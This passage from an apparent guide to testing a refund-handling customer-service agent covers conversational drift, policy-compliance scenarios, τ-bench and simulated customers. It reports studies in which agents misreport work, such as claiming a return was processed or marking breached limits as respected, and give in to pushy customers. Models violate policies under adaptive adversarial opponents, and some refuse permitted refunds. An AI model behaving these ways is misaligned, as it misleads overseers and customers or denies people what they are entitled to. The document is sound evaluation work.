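The agent may have forgotten the rule. It still receives the 30-day limit in its input but no longer applies it, even when a polite customer asks only once.

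The agent may have a wrong record of the facts. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who wanted refunds on two orders, each paid to the other order's payment method, or to the original methods if the shop didn't allow that. The agent dropped the fallback, pursued the swap and said it had processed the return. In the shop, this fault would appear as a mismatch between what the agent tells the customer and what the database contains. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) reports that missed details, such as an order number, made up 23.5% of errors in customer-service dialogues at 8 turns and 35.9% at 32. These are shares of all errors, so they don't measure how often an agent misses a detail.

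The agent may give in under pressure. In a transcript from *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a customer refuses to send photos of a bad order and demands a refund. The model writes in its reasoning that it can't authorise compensation without evidence, then agrees to proceed with the refund. The shop's agent would fail this way after a third or fourth demand, but not in an equally long conversation with a customer who doesn't push.

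Finally, the harness may have dropped a fact the model needs, like the coat's delivery date, from the context. An assertion on the context will catch this.

Some failures late in a conversation are unrelated to its length. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) labelled the worst failure in each of 1,875 real conversations, and some were ordinary model errors.

### Why a falling success rate doesn't prove drift

If an agent has a 99% chance of handling each turn correctly, however long the conversation has been, it will get through 20 turns without a failure in 82% of conversations (0.99²⁰) and through 40 turns in 67%. Drift is a rise in the failure rate per turn, so this agent does not drift, even though longer conversations are more likely to contain a failure.

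The hazard is the share of conversations that fail on a given turn, out of those that had not failed earlier. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), the best models had failed in half of their test conversations by about turn 15. A constant hazard of 4.5% per turn would produce the same result, so this result alone doesn't show drift. However, failures were most frequent at turns 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which suggests that the hazard varied.

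Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models make errors at a constant rate. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model should have an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best one in this test made an error within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the runs went on. Each step was scored by whether it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't count again later.

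A hazard can also be highest at the start. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a game in which an agent earns more by waiting 20 steps than by taking a reward early. About 18% of agents took it early. If the hazard were constant, about 1% would have taken it at each step, but 6% took it at the start. The hazard was nearly flat for some of the eight models, spiked early for others, and rose at both ends for others. Most of the models are now old, and waiting for a reward is very different from customer service, but the test shows that one average can hide very different patterns.

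The hazard can fall over later turns even if no conversation becomes safer, because the conversations most likely to fail drop out first. Suppose half of the shop's conversations are difficult and fail 10% of the time on each turn, while the other half never fail. The hazard is then 5% on turn 1 and about 1% on turn 20. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, challenged nine models up to eight times on answers they had got right. Abrupt changes in the user's messages raised the risk of a wrong answer, but the risk was lower when the total change was large. The researchers suggest that the models adapted, though the same result could arise if only the easier conversations lasted long enough to accumulate much change.

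### The same request at turns 2, 10 and 30

The shop can avoid this selection effect by making the same request in every conversation and at every length. It starts with a conversation with a verified customer whose coat arrived 41 days ago, and makes three copies in which the customer asks for the refund at turn 2, turn 10 or turn 30. The copies have to be separate because a refusal at turn 2 would stay in the context and make a later refusal more likely. A fourth copy puts everything the customer says into a single message.

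The pass rates below are invented, but each row would point to a different explanation.

| Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 30 | Single message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | No drift on this request |
| 98% | 94% | 86% | 97% | The failure rate rises as the conversation goes on |
| 98% | 94% | 86% | 87% | The amount of information matters, and its division into turns doesn't |
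| 88% | 88% | 88% | 97% | Spreading the information over messages does harm, but extra turns add none |

Each scenario appears at every length, so the comparison between turns is paired. The shop needs about 290 scenarios to detect a fall in the pass rate from 98% to 94% with 80% power, if 5% of scenarios fail only at the later turn and 1% fail only at the earlier one.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models hold dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, and asked the same test questions after every cut. This saves computation because each long dialogue is generated only once, however many questions follow it.

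Models told to play a character gradually stopped sounding like that character, especially when users had been giving them ordinary tasks. They refused harmful requests more often as the dialogues went on. They also refused harmless requests more often, but only in dialogues about the character. The shop should therefore fill the turns before its test request with topics its own customers talk about. It should also repeat the test with a refund that the policy allows, to check whether the agent is just becoming more cautious.

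### Information spread over several messages

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the best-known experiment with a single-message control. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. For example, a simulated user first asks how long it takes to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs are needed, how fast they are made and how fast they melt. They gave each task to fifteen models in three forms, ten times per form: the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and one piece per turn.

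The models scored 95.1% of their original-instruction score when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting and rewording the text did little harm. Scores fell by 39% on average when the models received one piece per turn. They often answered before they had all the information, guessed what was missing, and then relied on those guesses.

Most of the loss was in reliability. For each instruction, the researchers compared a good run (the 90th percentile of the ten) with a bad one (the 10th). The good run's score fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. One trial per scenario would therefore give the shop a poor idea of how much conversations can vary.

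In a smaller test with two models, the loss appeared as soon as the information was split across two messages, and splitting it across as many as eight made little further difference. The effect is therefore not quite drift in the sense of a rising hazard. A refund agent with this fault would mishandle customers who explain their problem bit by bit, even in short conversations.

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison on the same benchmark. The gap between giving the full instruction at once and spreading it over several turns was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest gap, so a team can't predict the gap from the full-instruction score. The replication has no control that puts all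 the pieces in one message, but the earlier 95.1% suggests that rewording explains little of the gap.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search for documents and found the gap with every search method it tried. Part of the gap arose because splitting a question across messages also changes what the search finds. If a customer writes "the zip broke" in one message and "I've had it six weeks" in the next, the shop's search may miss the 30-day rule that it would have found from one complete question.

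Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, dropping sharply on the second question and changing little after that, while a Llama model kept getting worse. But follow-up questions may simply be harder than the first, and the later averages come from fewer threads, with 238 at the start and 40 by the sixth question. Testing with a fixed request avoids both problems.

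### Rules that stop working

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether twelve models followed eight formatting rules at different points in a conversation. Three rules told the models to include something, such as an incident number, and five told them to avoid something, such as bullet points. After reading the rules, the models worked through a scripted computer fault. The user made the same request for a full report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, depending on the trial.

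Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% to 10%. Gemma 4 broke no rule at any length in the version without extra tools. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. That is broader than the results support, because most of the other prohibitions held up well, including bans on headings and on the word "however". Asking for a long report also encourages bullet points. A rule against late refunds may come under similar pressure when a customer keeps asking for one, but the experiment didn't test a rule of that kind.

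The number of tokens in the context predicted failures, and adding the number of turns did not improve the prediction. Length isn't the whole explanation, because adding 20 realistic tool descriptions caused more violations in two models, while neutral filler of similar length caused few or no extra violations. So the shop should test with its real tools loaded and record tokens as well as turns.

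A model that breaks a rule late in a conversation may still be able to restate it correctly. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on 38 research briefs with firm limits, such as a maximum budget. The user then either said "Continue" or pushed for changes, such as making the proposal more novel. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the limits in a separate copy of the conversation, so the question couldn't affect later turns.

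The models restated the limits almost perfectly, but many of their proposals no longer respected them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 8% and 93% of the proposals written under pressure stretched or broke a limit, depending on the model tested. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42% to 99%. Most of the breaches Opus found were mild, but human raters found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals written under pressure and 8% of those written in one go. Pressure also did more harm than the same number of neutral turns, so the length of the conversation was not the only cause.

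Much of the change came early. With Gemini Flash-Lite, 42% of proposals stretched or broke a limit at turn 1, 79% at turn 2 and 87% at turn 5. With GPT-5.4, the share never went above 21%.

In the study, an output cap at first made Gemini 3.1 Pro seem to forget the limits. The cap had cut off its answers, and its restatement accuracy rose from 81.2% to 100% with a higher cap. The models were also poor judges of their own work, so asking an agent whether it followed the refund policy is no substitute for checking. Of the 229 breached limits that the models listed in their final checklists, they marked 223 as respected and flagged none.

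In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift usually levels off. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for good behaviour. For three small or older open models, the difference fluctuated around a steady level over eight to ten turns. Reminding the models of the goal reduced the difference, for example from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

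The study is weak evidence about a refund agent, because the models played the customer in its retail and airline conversations. A model could also differ from GPT-4.1 by a steady amount while making bad decisions throughout. The researchers infer that a force pulls models back toward their usual level, because unusually large differences tended to shrink on the next turn. The same happens in any noisy measurement, even one that is slowly rising.

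### Changing the model in mid-conversation

If the shop releases a new model while some customers are halfway through a conversation, the new model has to continue from replies that the old one wrote. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, using every ordered pair of nine models and 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. The first model in each pair wrote every reply except the last, which the second model wrote. The researchers compared the result with conversations that the second model had written alone.

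On three-turn writing tasks with accumulating instructions, switching models mid-conversation changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 points. Eighteen of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about four expected by chance. GPT-5-nano did 13 points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, probably because it copied a format that already met the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly 8 points worse when GPT-5-nano had written them. On questions about a passage, the new model sometimes stuck to the earlier model's answers even though it could check them against the passage.

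The researchers recommend running the openings of old conversations through a new model before upgrading to it. Their results also suggest that if the shop's fixed-request test reuses 30-turn conversations written by its old model, the old model's good replies may make the new one look better than it is. To measure the new model's drift, the shop should have that model write all of the earlier replies.

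### Why the findings conflict

| Experiment | Turns | What happened as the conversation grew |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and Hayashi | 1–8 | Large loss by the second message, then little change |
| Kruthof, Gemini Flash-Lite | 1–5 | Most of the loss at turn 2, then roughly level |
| Kruthof, GPT-5.4 | 1–5 | No clear change |
| Dongre and colleagues | 8–10 | Fluctuation around a steady level |
| Gamage, Mistral Large 3 | 5–25 | Obedience to one ban kept falling |
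| Gamage, Gemma 4 | 5–25 | Almost no violations |
| Sinha and colleagues, without reasoning | Up to 100 | Accuracy per step kept falling |

Some of the findings only appear to conflict, because an experiment that stops at turn 5 or 10 can't rule out a decline that continues to turn 25. Results also depend heavily on the model, since two models could behave completely differently under identical conditions.

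Whether reasoning helps seems to depend on the task. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, replaced their earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Large models that answered directly were almost perfect after a correct history and got worse as the share of planted errors grew. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But when Laban and Hayashi split instructions across turns, the performance of the two reasoning models they tested dropped as much as that of the others. A likely reason is that the running-total task gave a model everything it needed on each turn, while with split instructions it had to detect that information was missing.

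No published curve will therefore tell the shop how its own agent behaves on turn 30.

### Tests for the refund agent

The shop can start by testing the coat request at turns 2, 10 and 30, once with a patient customer and once with one who keeps pushing. If the agent fails only with the pushy customer, it is giving in to pressure. If it fails with both, an engineer should first check whether the rule and the delivery date were in the model's input, and then ask the model to restate them in a separate copy of the conversation. A model that states the rule correctly and still breaks it probably needs a limit in the refund tool more than another reminder. In Kruthof's study, stopping to go over the brief lowered the breach rate for Qwen3 from 55% to 36% but barely changed it for Llama 3.3.

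To catch wrong records, code should compare the conversation with the database at several points, not just at the end. At turn 10, for example, the test can ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, to list the refunds it has made, the orders under discussion and anything the customer is still waiting for. The first mismatch shows roughly where the record went wrong. A check only at the end might miss the error if the agent had looked up the order again.

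Customers also correct themselves. Suppose one asks for a refund on order 77 and two turns later writes, "Sorry, I meant 78." The test passes if the agent refunds only order 78, and the control is a conversation that mentions only order 78. Agents may do badly on this test because their own earlier replies mislead them. Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. After the change, 51% of the failed conversations succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Some of these outcomes would have changed on a rerun even with the original replies, but in a control on 40 selected conversations with one model, replacing the replies had a large benefit beyond the effect of rerunning.

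The same result is a reason to test whether summaries help or hurt. A summary may remove a mistake that would have misled the agent, or it may remove a detail the agent needs, such as the delivery date. The shop can run each long conversation several times with the full history and several times with a summary, generating a new summary each time. Repeated trials are needed because a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

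Pauses need their own test cases because circumstances can change while the customer is away. In one case, an employee refunds the camera during the pause, so the agent should check the order again before paying. In another, the customer asks for a refund on day 29 and comes back to confirm it on day 31. The shop's policy doesn't say whether that refund is allowed, so the team would have to settle the rule before grading the case.

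Finally, the shop needs to know how long its real conversations are. The 100-round dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Suppose 80% of the shop's refund requests come in the first five turns, 17% in turns 6 to 20, and 3% later, with failure rates of 1%, 2% and 10%. The overall failure rate is then 1.4%. A simple average over a suite with equal numbers of cases from each group would give 4.3%. But a suite of 300 cases in the real proportions would have only nine late requests, too few to measure the failure rate of a group that causes a fifth of all failures. The shop should include more late requests than their real share, then weight each group's failure rate by its real share.

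Conversations often run long because something has already gone wrong. A test case lengthened with friendly questions about shoe sizes won't show how 20 turns of complaints and failed attempts affect the agent. Testing how an agent handles an argument also requires a simulated customer, because a fixed script can't respond to what the agent says.

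## Simulated conversations that test compliance with a written policy

In a simulated conversation, an LLM writes the customer's messages based on a private instruction, such as "You want your money back for a lamp, and you are in a hurry." The agent answers as it would in live use. Before grading the conversation, a team has to decide what the policy requires in that exact situation, which a one-line rule often doesn't make clear.

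### From one clause to five scenarios

These scenarios test the shop's rule that refunds above $100 go to a person. In each one, the customer has already passed the identity check, and the goods arrived 12 days ago unless the scenario gives another date.

- A customer wants $240 back for a camera. The agent must pass the request to a person and pay nothing.
- A customer wants $99 back for a lamp. The agent must pay, and passing the request to a person counts as a failure.
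- A customer gets $60 back for a shirt, then asks for $60 back on a second shirt from the same order.
- A customer wants $240 back for a coat that arrived 41 days ago.
- A customer asks whether she can return a $95 jacket, and the agent correctly says that it can refund her. After some questions about packaging, on turn six she asks for the money plus the $12 she paid for delivery. The total is now $107, so the request must go to a person.

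The shirts and the coat have no correct result until the shop clarifies its policy. The rule doesn't specify whether the $100 limit covers one refund or a whole order. The guard in the refund tool adds up all refunds on an order, so the second shirt has to go to a person, and the written policy should state this too. Otherwise the agent may promise a $60 refund that the tool then blocks. For the coat, one clause requires sending the request to a person and another forbids the refund. If the shop decides that the 30-day limit comes first, the agent should refuse. Anthropic points out that two engineers can interpret the same specification differently in an edge case, and that writing the tests resolves the difference.

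The lamp scenario tests for wrongful refusal. Without it, an agent that passed every refund request to a person would look careful, because it would handle the camera and jacket scenarios correctly. Each forbidden request therefore needs a permitted counterpart that differs only in the fact that determines whether the policy allows it. The jacket's counterpart is the same conversation with a $3 delivery charge, which brings the total to $98. The shop should report the pass rates for forbidden and permitted requests separately, because an edit to the prompt can easily raise one and lower the other.

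### A coverage table

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* sorts risks into six categories and gives each its own kind of test. A team can similarly use a table to match each clause of a policy to the scenarios that test it.

| Scenario | Identity check | Refund up to $100 | Larger refunds to a person | 30-day limit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 camera | | | Yes | | Handover, no refund |
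| $99 lamp | | Yes | Yes | | $99 refund, no handover |
| Two $60 shirts | | Yes | Yes | | One $60 refund, then handover |
| $240 coat, day 41 | | | Yes | Yes | Refusal, no refund |
| $95 jacket plus $12 | | Yes | Yes | | Handover, no refund |

The identity column is empty, and no scenario checks that the agent still pays on day 30. The four clauses form six pairs, and these scenarios cover only two. For example, none has an unverified customer asking about a small refund.

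A filled cell means only that a scenario involves the clause. The team can test whether the scenario would catch a breach by reversing the clause in a test copy of the agent and checking that the scenario then fails. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) plants such faults in customer-service agents, including a reversed rule about when to hand a customer over. Another fault removed the tool for exchanging delivered goods, but none of the 50 generated retail scenarios mentioned that tool in its pass criteria. A coverage table would have revealed this gap. In scenarios with both a database check and an LLM judge, the two graders agreed on 74% of 99 transcripts, only slightly more than the 71% or so expected by chance.

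### How τ-bench works

Most current tests of this kind descend from τ-bench, a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A retail task runs as follows:

1. Code loads a fresh database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders.
2. The agent receives the shop's written policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.
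3. GPT-4 receives the customer's instruction. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money. She is in debt, sad and very brief.
4. The customer and the agent exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions.
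5. Code compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed, which here are the two possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64.

The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so the agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and states both amounts. Its messages can use any wording.

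This grading works only if each task has a single correct final database. To find ambiguous instructions, the researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those with low success rates. GPT-4o did best in the original tests, passing 61% of retail tasks and 35% of airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%.

### What a correct database can hide

On some airline tasks the right answer is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, slightly more than GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail ones.

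An agent can also pass without using the policy. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. They concluded that most of its successes came from common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are harder to guess, the score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

The shop can run both checks on its own suite before trusting the results. If an agent that does nothing passes a scenario, the scenario needs another criterion, such as requiring the agent to explain why the customer can't have the refund. If the real agent passes without the policy in its prompt, the scenario is still worth keeping, but it doesn't show that the agent follows the policy when common sense would suggest breaking it.

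Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a test despite breaching the policy, for example by processing a return that the customer never confirmed. Cao and colleagues found many such passes on this benchmark.

A false statement about the policy also leaves no trace in the database, and it can be expensive. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The shop therefore needs scenarios in which the customer only asks a question, such as how long they have to return a coat, and an LLM judge compares the answer with the policy.

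The database comparison can also fail a good agent. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor, by finding a loophole. If an agent found a loophole in the shop's policy, someone would have to decide whether the company is willing to allow it. If so, the test should accept that route, and if not, the policy needs a new clause.

### Successors and corrections

Sierra has extended the benchmark several times. In June 2025 it released *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which gives the customer tools too. It adds a telecoms domain where the customer operates a simulated phone and the agent has to talk them through the repair. A program combines small faults, such as airplane mode being on, into 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The program also confirms that a task doesn't pass until every repair step is complete, so an agent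 that does nothing fails.

According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 version includes a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. GPT-5.2 passed about a quarter of the tasks, and only 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed, so searching was not the only difficulty. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). These scores predate the models of late 2026.

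The same release added spoken conversations. *τ-Voice* reuses 278 of the text tasks with the same tools, policies and grading. Text agents that reason before answering passed about 85% of them. Voice agents passed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. If the agent misheard a name or email address, it couldn't verify the customer, and the rest of the task failed.

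In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (September 2026) had coding agents build the customer-service agent from a client's records and requirements. The best agent, built by Claude Opus 5, passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations. The coding agents read the records superficially, asked the client almost nothing, and tended to deliver the first design that ran.

| Version | Date | What it added | Reported scores |
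|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | June 2024 | Retail and airline customers | GPT-4o: 61% and 35% |
| τ²-bench | June 2025 | Customers who operate a phone | GPT-4.1: 34% on telecoms; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 49% |
| τ³-bench, banking | March 2026 | Rules spread over 698 documents | GPT-5.2: about 25%; GPT-5.5: 37.4% (May) |
| τ³-bench, voice | March 2026 | Spoken versions of 278 text tasks | 26–38% in realistic conditions |
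| τ^τ-bench | September 2026 | Building the agent itself | Claude Opus 5: 23.9% |

The tasks also contained many mistakes. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a project that ranks AI agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions in the policy. Some of the failures in the early airline scores were therefore caused by errors in the benchmark. For τ³-bench, Sierra corrected the older domains, using an audit by Amazon and contributions from Anthropic and others. Scores from before and after a correction aren't comparable, so a team that repairs its scenarios should retest the old version of its product on the repaired set.

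Leaked test tasks can also make benchmark results unreliable. In December 2025, Princeton HAL withdrew one agent's results because the worked examples in that agent's prompt included tasks from the test, according to its *TAU-bench Airline*.

None of these public benchmarks tests the shop's four rules. The shop can borrow the method and much of the code, but it has to write its own scenarios.

### Customers who try to get round the policy

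Most customers accept a clear refusal, but a few keep looking for a way around it. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tests models against both kinds of customer. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries, then kept 1,100 prohibitions that a grader can check from the conversation alone. GPT-4.1 also scored the replies from 1 to 5. The results below count only replies scored 5, which means an explicit violation.

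| Model | Prohibited request in one message | Same, after two to four harmless turns | Adaptive opponent, up to five conversations per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

A few harmless turns made little difference to the violation rate, except for the smaller Llama model. The rate jumped only when another LLM planned the conversation and adapted to each reply. So the study is evidence that these models violate their policies under adaptive attack, not that they follow them less reliably as conversations get longer.

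Another difference is that the last column gives the percentage of rules broken, where a rule counts as broken if any of up to five conversations, each of up to seven turns, led to a violation. For GPT-4o, 25.1% of rules corresponds to between 6% and 25% of single conversations. The rate would be 6% if every rule were equally easy to break, and 25% if the same rules broke every time.

The judge was only moderately reliable. On a small sample of GPT-4o's adversarial conversations, the judge's agreement with people was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people was 0.73. The suite also tests only prohibitions, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. All the models tested are now old, and a current one might do much better.

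The shop should include some persistent customers but report their results separately. Their failure rate shows how well the agent holds out against someone who is trying to break a rule, not how often ordinary customers get a forbidden refund.

### Customers with a goal

An agent can follow every rule and still not help the customer. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a three-layer framework that tests for this and reports results from 257 runs on one company's product over about three months.

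The first layer asks fixed questions and grades each reply. In the second, an LLM spends two to four turns asking follow-up questions that go deeper or change the subject. In the third, a simulated user has a goal, such as finding a fact, comparing options or getting something done. Each user has a manner, such as impatient or sceptical, and gives up after a set number of turns, between two and eight.

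In one example, a user asks which option has the highest score and then says, "Apply it to my project." The agent answers correctly but then tells the user they can configure the option in the settings. The first layer would pass both replies, since neither is wrong. The third layer fails the conversation because the agent never applied the option. This pattern occurred in 23% of the scenarios that combined research with an action.

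Quality scores from the different layers were almost unrelated within a single run, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.14. Maiorano takes this as evidence that each layer catches different failures. It may be, but noisy scores would also produce low correlations. Running one layer twice on an unchanged product would help distinguish the two explanations. If the two sets of scores were also weakly correlated, noise could explain the low correlations between layers.

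The pass rate in tests with simulated users rose from about 57% to 70% during two weeks of fixes. Part of that gain may come from tuning to the test, if the same scenarios guided the fixes and measured the improvement. A full run of the third layer costs $0.17, so the team could afford to add new scenarios.

Simulated goal-directed customers are a good way for the shop to find wrongful refusals. Suppose a customer asks for a $60 refund on a kettle on day ten, and the agent replies with a link to the returns page. The agent has broken no prohibition, but the customer hasn't received the refund that the policy allows.

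### How simulated customers differ from real ones

All these tests rely on the assumption that an agent that copes with simulated customers will also cope with real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by having 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench. The agent, GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customers. Its pass rate was higher, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models among the 31 simulators.

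The simulators were easier to deal with than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. A person might ask for help with a return "under Sarah", whereas a simulator often gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date in its first message. When something went wrong, people complained more, while simulators more often suggested trying something else.

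More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. The researchers also tried telling GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. On 50 tasks, this made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator also affects the pass rate. With GPT-4o as the agent, the pass rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A team that upgrades its simulator and its agent at the same time could easily attribute the effect of one change to the other.

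The researchers then had people in four countries try 18 of the retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's average pass rate with simulated customers was 50%. Its average with Americans was 45.2%, but the differences were larger for some groups of tasks and went in both directions. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on tasks where it had failed all five simulated trials, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had passed three of the five.

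Chance explains some of the first difference. A task with a true pass rate of 15% fails five trials in a row 44% of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. Chance is less likely to explain the second difference, although each group contained only three tasks.

The agent also served some people worse than others. It succeeded with 50.6% of Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 percentage points. A suite with one simulated customer can't detect a change that widens such a gap.

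*SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier comparison, had more encouraging results. According to Maiorano's summary, simulators with user profiles achieved a correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. But the study tested chat assistants, and a simulator that is good enough for rating chat may not be a realistic customer for an agent that issues refunds.

An overly easy simulator does less harm in regression testing than these gaps suggest, because both versions of the product face the same simulator. If it adds ten points to each version's score, the difference between them stays the same. The comparison is misleading when a change affects how the agent handles behaviour that the simulator lacks. For example, an edit might stop the agent from asking which order a customer means. Simulated customers who volunteer the order number would never expose this fault, but real customers who leave it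 out would encounter it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The shop could ask staff from outside the agent team to play 50 of its scenarios with both versions of the agent. Fifty conversations per version are too few to detect a small regression, but enough to reveal that real people omit details the simulator always supplies.

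Participants in such a check shouldn't decide whether the agent followed the policy. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful. Some of the automatic checks were probably too strict, but a customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids will also report success.

### Separating simulator errors from agent errors

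A simulated customer can ruin a test by failing to follow its instructions. Barres and colleagues had two people read each of 200 conversations and mark the simulator's errors. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible, such as a request that contradicted the customer's goal.

| Domain | Conversations | With a critical error | With only harmless errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
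| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecoms | 50 | 6% | 10% |

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in telecoms to the simulated phone, whose status the customer reads from a tool instead of inventing. The shop could similarly give its simulated customer a tool that returns the order number and delivery date, so that it can't make them up.

If 12% of conversations fail because of the simulator, a perfect agent scores 88%, and a 3-point regression appears as about 2.6 points. Removing those conversations would help, but the team has to choose them carefully because real customers make mistakes too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40% of the failures with simulated customers and 62% of those with people.

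The shop should therefore keep a trial in which the simulated customer does something a real one might, such as giving the wrong order number or accepting a lamp without checking its features, because the agent has to cope with such customers. A trial is invalid if the simulated customer abandons its goal for no reason, starts writing as if it were the agent, or ends the conversation before making its request. Code can catch some of these errors, such as by checking that the refund request appears in the transcript. For the rest, the shop can use an LLM judge that is given the simulated customer's instruction, and have people check a sample of its verdicts.

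The same check has to cover trials that passed. If the team looks for simulator errors only when the agent fails, it will remove the failures those errors caused but keep the passes they caused, which will inflate the score.

Running the task without a simulated customer can help locate a fault. Barres and colleagues gave the agent a written summary of the problem and control of all the tools, including the customer's phone. Pass rates were 18 points higher than in conversation for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. If the shop's agent refunds too much even when it gets the whole request in one written ticket, the simulated customer isn't the cause. If it fails only in conversation, someone has to read the transcript to see whether the agent or the simulated customer made the mistake.

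Finally, the shop should compare the share of invalid trials between versions. Suppose 5% of trials are invalid with the old agent and 12% with the new one, using the same simulator. The new agent's replies are probably confusing the simulated customer, and they may confuse real customers as well. If the team discarded those trials, it would lose the evidence of the regression.

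## Replaying real traffic to estimate rare failures

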